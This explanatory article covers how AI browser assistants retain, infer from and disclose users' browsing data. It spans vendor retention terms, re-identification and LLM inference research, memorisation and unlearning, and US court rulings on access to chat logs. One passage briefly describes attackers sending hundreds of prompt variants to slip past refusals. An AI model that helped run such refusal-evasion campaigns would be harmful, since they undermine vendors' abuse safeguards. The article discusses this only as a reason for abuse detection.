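OpenAI now has several products that handle browsing context, and each keeps different copies of it. An ordinary chat stays until the user deletes it. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the history and isn't used to train models, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A file can outlast either kind of chat if ChatGPT has saved it separately in the user's Library or Space. On a Mac, the window for deleting a chat may include a checkbox for deleting its files too, but if it doesn't, saved files stay. In ChatGPT Classic, a screenshot can start uploading before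 the user sends the message.

OpenAI applies the user's ordinary ChatGPT data settings to pages the cloud browser reads. If the training setting is on, a page from a website the user is signed in to may end up in training data, even though the user never pasted it into a chat.

Computer History, which OpenAI released for the ChatGPT Mac app in mid-August 2026, collects far more. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that it uses the Mac's accessibility features to record clicks, typed text, window titles and on-screen text, in browsers and in other apps. It doesn't read hidden password fields or, according to OpenAI, private browsing windows. It is off by default and requires a Pro subscription or higher. An earlier feature, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, used screen captures for the same purpose.

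Kaspersky cites a test by forensic researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events. The app keeps these events on the Mac for up to 48 hours. During that time, it sends groups of related events to OpenAI's servers in hidden chat sessions, where a model writes a short summary such as "User replied to John Kaufman's email about delivery dates". The app then deletes the events and saves the summary on the Mac. OpenAI says it doesn't train on the hidden sessions or keep them unless the law requires it.

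The 48 hours therefore apply only to the raw events. The summaries stay on the Mac as unencrypted text, and when ChatGPT uses one in a conversation, OpenAI stores it under the same rules as any other chat. A sentence about a hospital bill could enter an unrelated conversation months later and stay there until the user deletes it.

Kaspersky sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of theft, but other outlets describe the storage the same way. MacStories reports the 48-hour limit and the local summaries. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* confirms that the files are unencrypted and adds that OpenAI hasn't released the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

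### One hospital bill under three vendors

Suppose a patient opens a hospital bill on day 0 and asks an assistant to explain a charge of $840. The assistant's answer repeats the charge and the name of the treatment. The patient keeps the default settings, sends no feedback and never deletes the chat. The table gives the last day on which each vendor's terms allow a copy to exist, counting a year as 365 days.

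| Vendor and setting | When the conversation is gone | Copies with a different limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, default | About day 548 | Page content: no date given. Reviewed chat: about day 1,095 |
| Google, Keep Activity off | Day 3 | Page content: no date given. Reviewed chat: about day 1,095 |
| OpenAI, default | No end date | De-identified copy: no date given |
| OpenAI, training off and chat deleted on day 0 | Day 30 | Separately saved file: no end date until the patient deletes it |
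| Anthropic, training allowed | No end date | De-identified training copy: about day 1,825 |
| Anthropic, training off and chat deleted on day 0 | Day 30 | Flagged chat: about day 730. Screenshot from the safety check: no date given |

Anthropic has two rows because its terms let users choose whether their data is used for training. An OpenAI temporary chat would also be deleted by day 30. The day 1,095 figure for Google's reviewed chats is based on the assumption that the three years start on the day of the conversation. If they start when someone reviews the chat, Google keeps the copy longer.

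With Keep Activity off, Google deletes the conversation ten times sooner than the others, but it gives no date for deleting the bill itself. How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep the chat depends mostly on whether the patient remembers to delete it. A patient who deletes it on day 10 can expect it to be gone by day 40, but one who forgets may still have it in the account years later.

Anthropic saves each Claude in Chrome side-panel session, including the screenshots, and the user can reopen it on another device. The patient may therefore have to delete a chat that also contains pictures of the bill.

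According to the current version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30-day limit starts when the user deletes a chat. In an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that it kept the chats of people who refused training for up to 30 days, which made it sound as though those chats would expire on their own. The current version omits that sentence. The five-year limit took effect on 28 September 2025, according to Anthropic, and covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. If the user later deletes such a chat, Anthropic won't train future models on it, but the article doesn't make clear whether the de-identified copy is also deleted early.

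All these dates come from the vendors' terms. Users can see that a chat is gone from their history, but they can't check whether the company has deleted it from its servers.

### What outlasts an opt-out

Feedback is the exception a careful user is most likely to trigger by accident. Suppose the assistant misreads the bill and the patient clicks the thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the patient has opted out. Google collects the feedback together with up to 24 hours of chats and any files in them, and lets specially trained teams review the material. It keeps this material for up to three years, even if Keep Activity is off and the chats would otherwise be kept for three days. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

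Safety checks also override the user's choice. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the scores from the check for up to seven. The scores contain less information than the text, but they still show that a system classed the chat as a violation. Automated checks make mistakes, so the company could also keep an innocent chat.

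Every vendor also makes an exception for legal obligations. OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons, and a court order has suspended its normal deletions once.

The last exception is data that no longer carries the user's identity. OpenAI doesn't promise to delete a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic may keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics, and Google's settings don't stop it from using chats to create anonymised data. How much this protects a person depends on what the company removes. Before training, Microsoft removes details such as names, phone numbers, account identifiers and addresses. That would help protect patients' identities in most hospital bills, but a rare treatment at a small hospital on a particular date could still point to one patient.

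Vendors can also keep memories for a longer or shorter time than the chats they came from. When a user turns off ChatGPT's ability to refer to past chats, OpenAI deletes what it had derived from them within 30 days but keeps the chats, so removing both takes two steps.

### Business terms and zero data retention

Business customers get better terms on training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, the service through which developers use its models. Under its enterprise terms, Microsoft doesn't use prompts or responses to train its foundation models, and Perplexity never trains on enterprise data. According to Google's administrator guide, *Gemini in Chrome*, Google doesn't use an organisation's content for training outside that organisation, or let people review it, without permission.

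Gemini's data protections depend more on the employee's licence than on the computer. An administrator can give Gemini to employees who don't have a qualifying Workspace licence, but Google then applies its consumer terms. Two colleagues could ask Gemini about the same customer's account page, and only one of them might have the business protections.

How long chats are stored depends partly on the employer, which may set its own retention period, possibly a long one. Backups of OpenAI's enterprise Library files may last up to 30 days after the file is deleted or expires.

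Under a zero data retention contract, the vendor doesn't store inputs and outputs after answering, usually with exceptions. Anthropic introduced a large exception on 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The terms for Anthropic's other models haven't changed.

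Anthropic's staff can't read the affected customers' stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

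The exception also affects companies that buy models from others. Perplexity tells enterprise customers that it has zero-data-retention agreements with its AI providers, including Anthropic. If Perplexity offered those customers a Mythos-class model, Anthropic's rule would seem to require 30 days of storage anyway. Customers would need to ask which models the agreements cover.

Zero data retention may not cover Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic's enterprise chat and its agent product, Cowork, use standard retention. On enterprise plans, the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session once an administrator has enabled Cowork in the cloud. A company could therefore have zero data retention for its developers while its employees' browser sessions remain in their histories.

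### Do vendors need to keep the data?

Vendors say they store conversations mainly to provide the service, detect abuse and improve their models. These are good reasons for keeping some data, but they don't justify every retention period in the table.

A vendor needs to keep chats only briefly to provide the service if the user doesn't want a history. Google uses the last 24 hours of a chat to answer follow-up questions, and it keeps chats for 72 hours partly in case its systems fail. People who want to return to a conversation months later need longer storage, but they could opt in to it.

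The case for keeping data to detect abuse is stronger. Anthropic points out that some attacks can be seen only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each version may look harmless, or like a single failed attempt, so a system that keeps no requests would miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns may be even harder to spot from one conversation.

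This supports keeping data for a while, but it doesn't establish how long. Google also cites safety as a reason for its 72-hour period, while Anthropic keeps data from Mythos-class models for ten times as long. Anthropic may be right that more capable models attract slower and more serious attacks, but its article doesn't show how many of them it would miss if it deleted the data after three days or a week. It also still allows zero data retention for its less capable models, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable for those. Abuse detection doesn't justify keeping a harmless chat about a hospital bill for 18 months, especially since vendors can keep flagged chats longer than the rest.

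Improving models is a weaker reason to keep any particular person's data. Microsoft argues that real conversations make Copilot more reliable and help it learn regional languages and cultural references. That is plausible, and a chat in which the assistant misread a bill could be especially useful. But vendors sell similar assistants to businesses and don't train on those businesses' data by default, so a user doesn't have to contribute conversations to get good answers. Consumers who contribute help everyone, including the businesses that don't.

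The effect of every consumer opting out is harder to predict. Mozilla doesn't train on Smart Window conversations, but it relies on models that other companies have trained. Vendors' choices about browsing data are more informative. Microsoft excludes its agent's screenshots and Journeys data from training, and OpenAI excluded ordinary browsing in Atlas by default. Both companies could still build and improve their models without that data, so it is difficult to argue that they need to train on pages such as a hospital bill.

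## What can be learned about a person from the data?

A hospital bill contains a name, a treatment and an amount. A company that also holds the patient's other pages could infer facts that appear on none of them, such as the patient's income or religion, using only the stored data. A model might also repeat part of the bill to a stranger, but only if the company trains it on the data, and the evidence for this is weaker.

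### Why a browsing history identifies a person

Hardly anyone visits the same combination of websites as anyone else, even though most people visit the same few popular ones. In *Replication* (2020), Mozilla researchers Bird, Segall and Lopatka repeated a 2012 study to measure how distinctive these combinations are. In the summer of 2019, they collected two weeks of browsing history, with a week's gap between them, from about 52,000 Firefox users who had given permission. They reduced each history to a list of websites, ignoring which pages people opened and how often.

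The study counted only sites from a ready-made list of popular ones and found 48,919 different histories, 99% of them each unique to one participant. Because many people shared some of the remaining histories (559 had visited google.com and nothing else on the list), about 93% of participants had a unique history. With only the 100 most visited sites, 95% of the different histories were still unique, but only about two-thirds of participants had one.

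A unique history is useful for tracking only if the person's habits last. To test this, Bird and colleagues took each user's first week of browsing and looked for the most similar second week in the pool. They measured similarity by dividing the number of sites that appeared in both weeks by the number that appeared in either. Someone who visited 40 sites each week, 20 of them the same, would score 20/60, or one-third.

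Among the 19,263 people who had visited more than 50 sites, the best match based on the 10,000 most visited sites was the right person about half the time. With only the top 100 sites, it was right less than 10% of the time, so a history can be unique and still be a poor way to recognise someone two weeks later. For people with more than 150 sites, the rate rose to about 80%, in a smaller pool of 1,766. Cutting the number of candidates to a tenth raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, so a company with millions of users would have a harder task, but it could also use the times and frequencies of visits, which the researchers left out.

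Later studies report higher figures on smaller groups. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% of 2,148 people in Germany had a unique combination of four most-visited websites. It does not claim that this lasts beyond the short term. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that correctly identified the person behind a short burst of browsing 90% of the time, among 2,140 people.

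That 90% should be treated as a large overestimate. The network also received demographic details, which never change for a given person, and bursts recorded minutes apart could be split between the training and test data. Elsaghbini and colleagues themselves call the result an upper bound. The two studies also appear to use the same month of data from the same panel, so they don't independently confirm each other.

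An AI browser's vendor usually knows who the user is from the account. Re-identification matters when the vendor removes that link but keeps the data, as Google does with chats it sends to reviewers. To identify the user again, whoever holds the data needs other information to compare it with. Su and colleagues used social media, because people tend to post links to pages they have read. *Synthetic Browsing Histories for 50 Countries Worldwide* reports that the team matched anonymous browsing histories to the right X account in 52% of cases, in an experiment with 60 simulated users.

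Replacing websites with topics makes people harder to re-identify. When Bird and colleagues sorted the sites into 281 subject categories, the re-identification rate for people with more than 50 sites fell to 8%. A browser memory that records "interested in vegan food" is therefore harder to trace to someone than a list of vegan websites. But anyone who knows whose memory it is can read the interest directly instead of inferring it from the sites.

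### What models infer from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that a general chatbot model could guess people's incomes from their writing with a prompt. Before language models, a company had to collect labelled examples and train a program to do this. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. The best model's first guesses were 85% correct. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the location is Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

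The researchers could not check with the Reddit users, so "correct" means that a model agreed with the researchers' own reading of the profile. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The models did the work for about a hundredth of what human readers would cost, and that finding is more durable than the accuracy figures.

More recently, Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Participants also reported their age, gender and country, so inferences could be checked against their answers. The researchers discarded messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download.

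The model was most successful at identifying country. It placed 95% of the Indians in the right country but only 53% of the Pakistanis. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, but even without them, a browsing history written in Portuguese points to Brazil. The model identified gender correctly about 76% of the time, while always guessing "man" would have scored 66%. It recognised 89% of the men and half of the women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group.

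The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In explaining its guesses, it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and up-to-date interests as a sign that they were young. These stereotypes may give some protection to a woman in Lagos who writes software, but a company that acts on the model's guess will treat her as someone she is not.

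For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches were better for guessing religion and income, while chats were better for age, education and voting preference. Income and voting preference were hard to guess from any source. An AI browser can hold both searches and chats for the same person, but the study didn't test what a model could infer from the two combined.

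Learning about a person's health takes less guesswork, because people mention it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a model to classify 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in 21% of them. The category is broad, and its largest group consists of people who gave their age, gender or job while asking a health question. About 3.6% of conversations carried a high risk, for instance because they named a clinic along with a condition.

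ChatGPT had also saved 7,051 memories about these users. In 95% of cases, the message that led to the memory contained no request to remember anything. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with details altered, in which a question about a cough became a lasting note about the user's symptoms. The data ends in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced a newer system that builds memories in the background from many conversations.

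These studies mostly used chats and posts rather than web pages. The profiling tests by Vekaria and colleagues came closer to browsing, but they gave only weak evidence that assistants profile people from the pages they read. The newer studies show that a model could do so if a vendor instructed it to. Users have difficulty anticipating what a model could infer. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) asked 240 Americans to judge this for short texts, and participants did only a little better than chance.

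### Five harmless pages

Suppose 2% of a browser's users are pregnant, and one user opens the five pages below in a week. None of the pages mentions pregnancy. The table shows how many times more likely a pregnant user is to open each page than a user who is not pregnant. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Page | Ordinary reason to open it | Times likelier if pregnant | Chance of pregnancy so far |
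|---|---|---|---|
| Which cheeses contain unpasteurised milk | A dinner party | 4 | 8% |
| Ingredients of a retinol face cream | Dry skin | 3 | 20% |
| The employer's leave policy | A long holiday | 3 | 42% |
| Pillows for side sleepers | A sore neck | 3 | 69% |
| Cars with a large boot | A new dog | 2 | 82% |

The calculation starts from the odds, which are 2 to 98, and multiplies them by the figure for each page:

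2/98 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 ≈ 4.4.

Odds of 4.4 to 1 are a probability of about 82%. No single page was enough to suggest that pregnancy was likely. Pregnancy was still very unlikely after the cheese page, and the car page would have been almost no help as the first clue.

The method overstates the evidence by treating the pages as independent, when the user's partner or a midwife might also open all five. If the overlap reduced the combined factor from 216 to 40, the probability would be 45%. That is too low to conclude that the user is pregnant, but an advertiser could still act on it, because it loses very little by being wrong half the time. The harm to the user is greater, particularly if the advertisements continue after a miscarriage.

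A language model doesn't need such a table, because it has learned from enormous amounts of text which things tend to occur together. It can also use details the table leaves out, such as the dates.

### Why removing names doesn't prevent this

The five pages contain no names, so software that deletes names would leave them unchanged. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial anonymisation tool and found that models could still infer many of the commenters' attributes, partly from regional slang.

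*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a typical case. Someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and crowds before Maghrib, the sunset prayer, and remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. The place names suggest Doha, and the school memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33. That age range is too narrow, since someone who was seven in 2010 could have the same memory, but a rough age and a city rule out nearly everyone in the world.

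The last step is to find the actual person, which used to take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with web search could do this. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They then summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The agents correctly identified 226 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

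People who link to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after redacting some details. By the researchers' own judgement, it correctly identified 9 of the 33 people and misidentified 2. These transcripts are probably closer to what a vendor holds after removing the account name, because a company had already tried to protect the people in them.

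### People who never used the product

A browser assistant sends the vendor other people's words along with the user's. If a manager asks for a summary of an email thread, the vendor receives what every colleague wrote in it, perhaps including one colleague's explanation for a sick day. A friend's message about a divorce can reach the vendor the same way. The settings of the person who opened the message apply, even if the friend has turned off training in their own account or has no account.

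The bystander also can't see the copy. Deleting the chat is up to the user, who has little reason to think of doing so. The inferences described above can be made about bystanders too, from less text but often with a name attached, because emails identify their senders.

Contact lists are the clearest example of user data that also reveals information about other people. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 4 June 2026, a user who connects their contacts uploads information from their device's address book. OpenAI checks which contacts use its services and tells the user if any of the others join later, so it has to keep some record of people who haven't signed up. This feature is separate from the browser's reading of pages, and the user chooses to turn it on, but the people in the address book don't get that choice.

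### Profiles for advertising

OpenAI's promise not to share conversations with advertisers is narrower than Google's promise not to use Gemini chats for ads, because a company can use a conversation to choose an ad without showing the conversation to the advertiser. For example, a company could infer from a chat that someone is expecting a child and show them an ad aimed at expectant parents, without telling the advertiser what it inferred.

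OpenAI also reserves the right to share aggregated or de-identified data with third parties, and says it won't try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. That should be enough to protect privacy in aggregated data, such as the number of people who asked about prams, but the Hacker News experiment suggests it might not be enough for individual records.

The advertisements on a page can also give an assistant clues about a person, because advertising systems choose what to show each person based on what they already know or guess about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a model more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australians had seen on Facebook. From these alone, the model guessed users' education, employment and party preference better than a baseline built from census figures, and about as well as human readers.

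Chen and colleagues were worried about malicious browser extensions, which can read a page as easily as an AI assistant can. A screenshot of a news feed also includes the ads, so a vendor that stores such screenshots holds a partial copy of the user profile another company used to choose those ads, even if the vendor doesn't want it.

### What a trained model can repeat

Unlike storing a passage, training a model on it changes the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). The model predicts each next word in the passage, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, such as how hospital bills are laid out. Sometimes the model also becomes able to reproduce a particular passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

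The usual test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the exact original text. If it does so for 3 passages out of 1,000, the extraction rate is 0.3%. The rate depends on the length of the opening and on how strictly the test defines a match. If the match must be exact, a model that gets one digit of a phone number wrong would be counted as safe, even though it has revealed the rest.

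Membership inference, a weaker attack, tests only whether a given text was in the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes one method, Min-K% Prob, which looks at the words in a passage that the model rates least likely. If the model assigns even those words a fairly high probability, the passage was probably in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, so this reveals little about a hospital bill, but it could help someone prove that a vendor had trained on the bill.

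Memorisation is more likely when text is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. Staab and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues found a log-linear relationship with both. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raises the memorised share by a roughly constant amount, and so does each tenfold increase in model size.

A model is unlikely to memorize a bill that appears once in its training data. It is more likely to memorize a colleague's mobile number in an email signature, because the signature recurs in every message of every thread. Agents also repeat text by resending pages, so a vendor that trained on each request separately could turn one bill into twenty copies. Removing duplicates before training would solve most of this problem, and developers have another reason to do it because duplicates waste computing time.

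Carlini and colleagues also recovered personal information from a model by querying it. But their result concerns training data in general and doesn't show a page from one person's browser turning up in another person's chat. On this evidence, that risk is plausible but not demonstrated, and the chance for any single page is probably small. A vendor could measure the risk by adding invented bills to its training data, some once and some many times, and then trying to extract them. Outsiders would struggle to do the same because they can't inspect the data that ChatGPT or Gemini learned from.

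An agent's stored memory, which is separate from the model's parameters, can also leak user data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who recovered private information from such a memory using only queries to the agent. This data is easier to remove than a passage the model has memorised, because the vendor can delete the stored entry.

### Why deletion doesn't reach the model

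When a user deletes a chat, the vendor can erase the file, but a model trained on the chat has no corresponding file to erase. The chat slightly changed a great many of the model's parameters, and millions of other texts changed the same parameters, so nobody can pick out the chat's effect.

The certain remedy is to retrain the model without the bill. Doing this for each request would be far too expensive with a large model, though a company could collect requests and honour them all when it trains the next version. Some designs reduce the cost by training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data, so that only one part needs retraining. This is harder to apply to a single large model that learns from all the data at once.

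Methods known as approximate unlearning take less computation. They train the existing model a little further so that it stops producing the passage. It is difficult to establish whether the information is gone, because the model may stop producing it for the original prompt but still produce it when the prompt is reworded. Later training may also bring the passage back. Too strong a correction can make the model less accurate on related subjects. A filter that blocks the passage in the output is simpler still, but it leaves the model unchanged and can miss a paraphrase.

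Unlearning also requires the vendor to know what to remove. If the vendor separated the chat from the user's account before training, as OpenAI may do, it might be unable to tell which bill belonged to the patient asking for its removal. Separating the two helps protect the patient from a curious employee, but it also makes the patient's request harder to honour.

Even perfect unlearning would not prevent inference. A model that was never trained on the patient's bill could still infer the diagnosis from next month's bill, because the inference relies on general knowledge of hospitals and treatments. Preventing this requires limiting which pages reach the vendor and how long the vendor keeps them.

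## Can courts, police and opposing lawyers obtain it?

A US court can usually order a vendor to hand over a conversation about a hospital bill if the vendor still has it. How hard the conversation is to obtain depends on who wants it and whether they want the text or only the account details. The fullest public test so far is a copyright lawsuit in which OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted and then give its opponents 20 million other chats.

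### From subpoena to search warrant

The weakest tool is a subpoena, a demand for records that a prosecutor or a lawyer in a civil case can usually send without a judge's approval. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when online services may disclose their customers' data, lets investigators use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address and payment details, and the times and network addresses of their connections. Police can use these details to identify the person behind an account they already know about, but the details don't show what that person read.

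For other records about an account, such as the times of individual chats, investigators need a court order, which requires giving a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The contents of a chat generally require a search warrant, for which police must show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. The Act's wording still lets police get some older messages without a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have insisted on one since.

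In civil discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other without any suspicion of a crime, as long as the documents are relevant and the burden of producing them is proportionate to what is at stake. The Act doesn't let a provider give a private litigant the contents of a customer's messages without consent, even in response to a subpoena. Lawyers therefore normally make the customer download the messages and hand them over, which the Act does little to prevent.

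### Whether the 1986 Act covers an AI assistant

Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people, such as email, and services that store or process data for their customers. A question to an assistant isn't a message to another person, so the first category fits poorly. The second fits better, but it protects contents only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and isn't allowed to access them for other purposes.

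A vendor that trains on chats by default, or uses them to choose advertisements, has given itself that permission. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Act protects a business customer whose contract forbids training but not a consumer who left the training setting on. An opposing lawyer could respond that improving the model is part of providing the service, and that Congress didn't intend a clause in the terms of use to remove protection from people's private papers.

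If the Act doesn't apply, police would still need a warrant wherever the constitution requires one. Losing the Act's ban on giving contents to private litigants would matter more, because the constitution has no equivalent.

### What the constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but for decades courts held that it didn't protect information a person had given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this third-party doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend the doctrine to phone companies' records of customers' locations, partly because people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

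The Court went further on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had shared the data by agreeing to let Google collect it. The justices rejected this argument by six votes to three (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and held that the police had conducted a search when they acquired the data.

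Part of the Court's reasoning, as its official summary describes it, could apply to AI browsers. People use Google's Location History as a personal journal. The Court compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. A saved conversation with an assistant looks more like these than like a bank's record of a payment. The Court also rejected the argument that two hours of data was too little to count.

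But the Court in *Chatrie* described the location data as "not truly shared" because users don't want a third party to see or use it. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a page does want the vendor's model to read it, so the government could argue that the user shared the page in the ordinary sense. The user could reply that an email service also reads messages to filter spam, and that wanting software to process a document is different from wanting the police to have it. The user's argument seems stronger, given the Court's own comparison with email, but the Court didn't decide the point.

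The decision also leaves open when a warrant that covers many people is valid. The majority left lower courts to decide whether the police had shown probable cause and described the data specifically enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

Reverse keyword searches, in which police ask a search engine for everyone who looked up particular words, raise the same problem. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), an arson case, police asked Google who had searched for the burned house's address. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, but it did not approve such warrants in general. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the lead opinion in Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, a view that is harder to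 defend after *Chatrie*.

Police could similarly demand that an AI vendor identify everyone who had a page about a particular address open while using the assistant. If a model could search the logs, police could also ask for people who seemed to be planning something, whatever words they had used. A judge would have good reason to refuse the second request because it would treat a model's guess as grounds for suspicion.

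### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, which the federal court in Manhattan now handles together. The publishers wanted logs of users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, either at users' request or under its normal retention rules.

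In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI never said it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

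OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may well be true of some users, but OpenAI also had to keep deleted chats about illness, debt and divorce.

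The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as developers using OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), it did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers with such an agreement, whose data OpenAI had never stored. If an employer had an Enterprise plan, an employee's deleted work chats could therefore still be erased on schedule, while chats the same person deleted from a personal account stayed on OpenAI's servers.

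The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), entered on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

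On 22 October 2025, OpenAI said that the remaining data came from April to September of that year and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The data probably starts in April because some chats that users deleted that month were still within OpenAI's 30-day removal period on 13 May. An American who deleted a conversation in June 2025 therefore could not be sure it was gone by autumn.

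### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that users had not deleted. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. By summer 2025 they were asking for 120 million, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI was offering 20 million. The 20 million were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, with none from business customers or the API.

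After the publishers accepted a sample of 20 million chats as a first step, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. The parties dispute whether it had already agreed to hand over the full sample. On 7 November 2025, in another order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang decided that this dispute didn't matter and ordered OpenAI to produce all of it. Wang wrote that OpenAI hadn't explained why it wasn't enough to remove identifying details and restrict the use of the material with a protective order. Wang also cited a music publishers' case in California in which a judge had made Anthropic produce an entire sample of five million records.

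Wang refused to reconsider. In a brief that December, OpenAI (2025) noted that Wang had also ordered it to give the logs to the authors. Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison with wiretaps because users had voluntarily disclosed their chats to the company. That reasoning is in tension with what the Supreme Court wrote about Google's users six months later in *Chatrie*, although that decision limits the police and not private litigants. Stein also reviewed Wang's decision only for error. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that it was "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", which is a weaker endorsement than a fresh decision on users' privacy would have been.

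By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, on 15 December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang counted 15.4 million logs, which works out at

19,000,000,000 / 15,400,000 ≈ 1,230 redactions per log.

Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Redacting enough to protect people can therefore make the evidence useless, while redacting less leaves them easier to identify.

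On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversation logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties would discuss privacy protections for these logs in a confidential settlement conference, which the people whose chats were at stake couldn't follow.

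On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the preservation order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million in the sample. They also allege that it could search its logs all along, despite telling the court otherwise, and had already de-identified a set of 78 million conversations. If the deletion allegation is true, some users who deleted old chats in 2025 did keep them out of the sample, contrary to what the court had ordered and what OpenAI had told the public.

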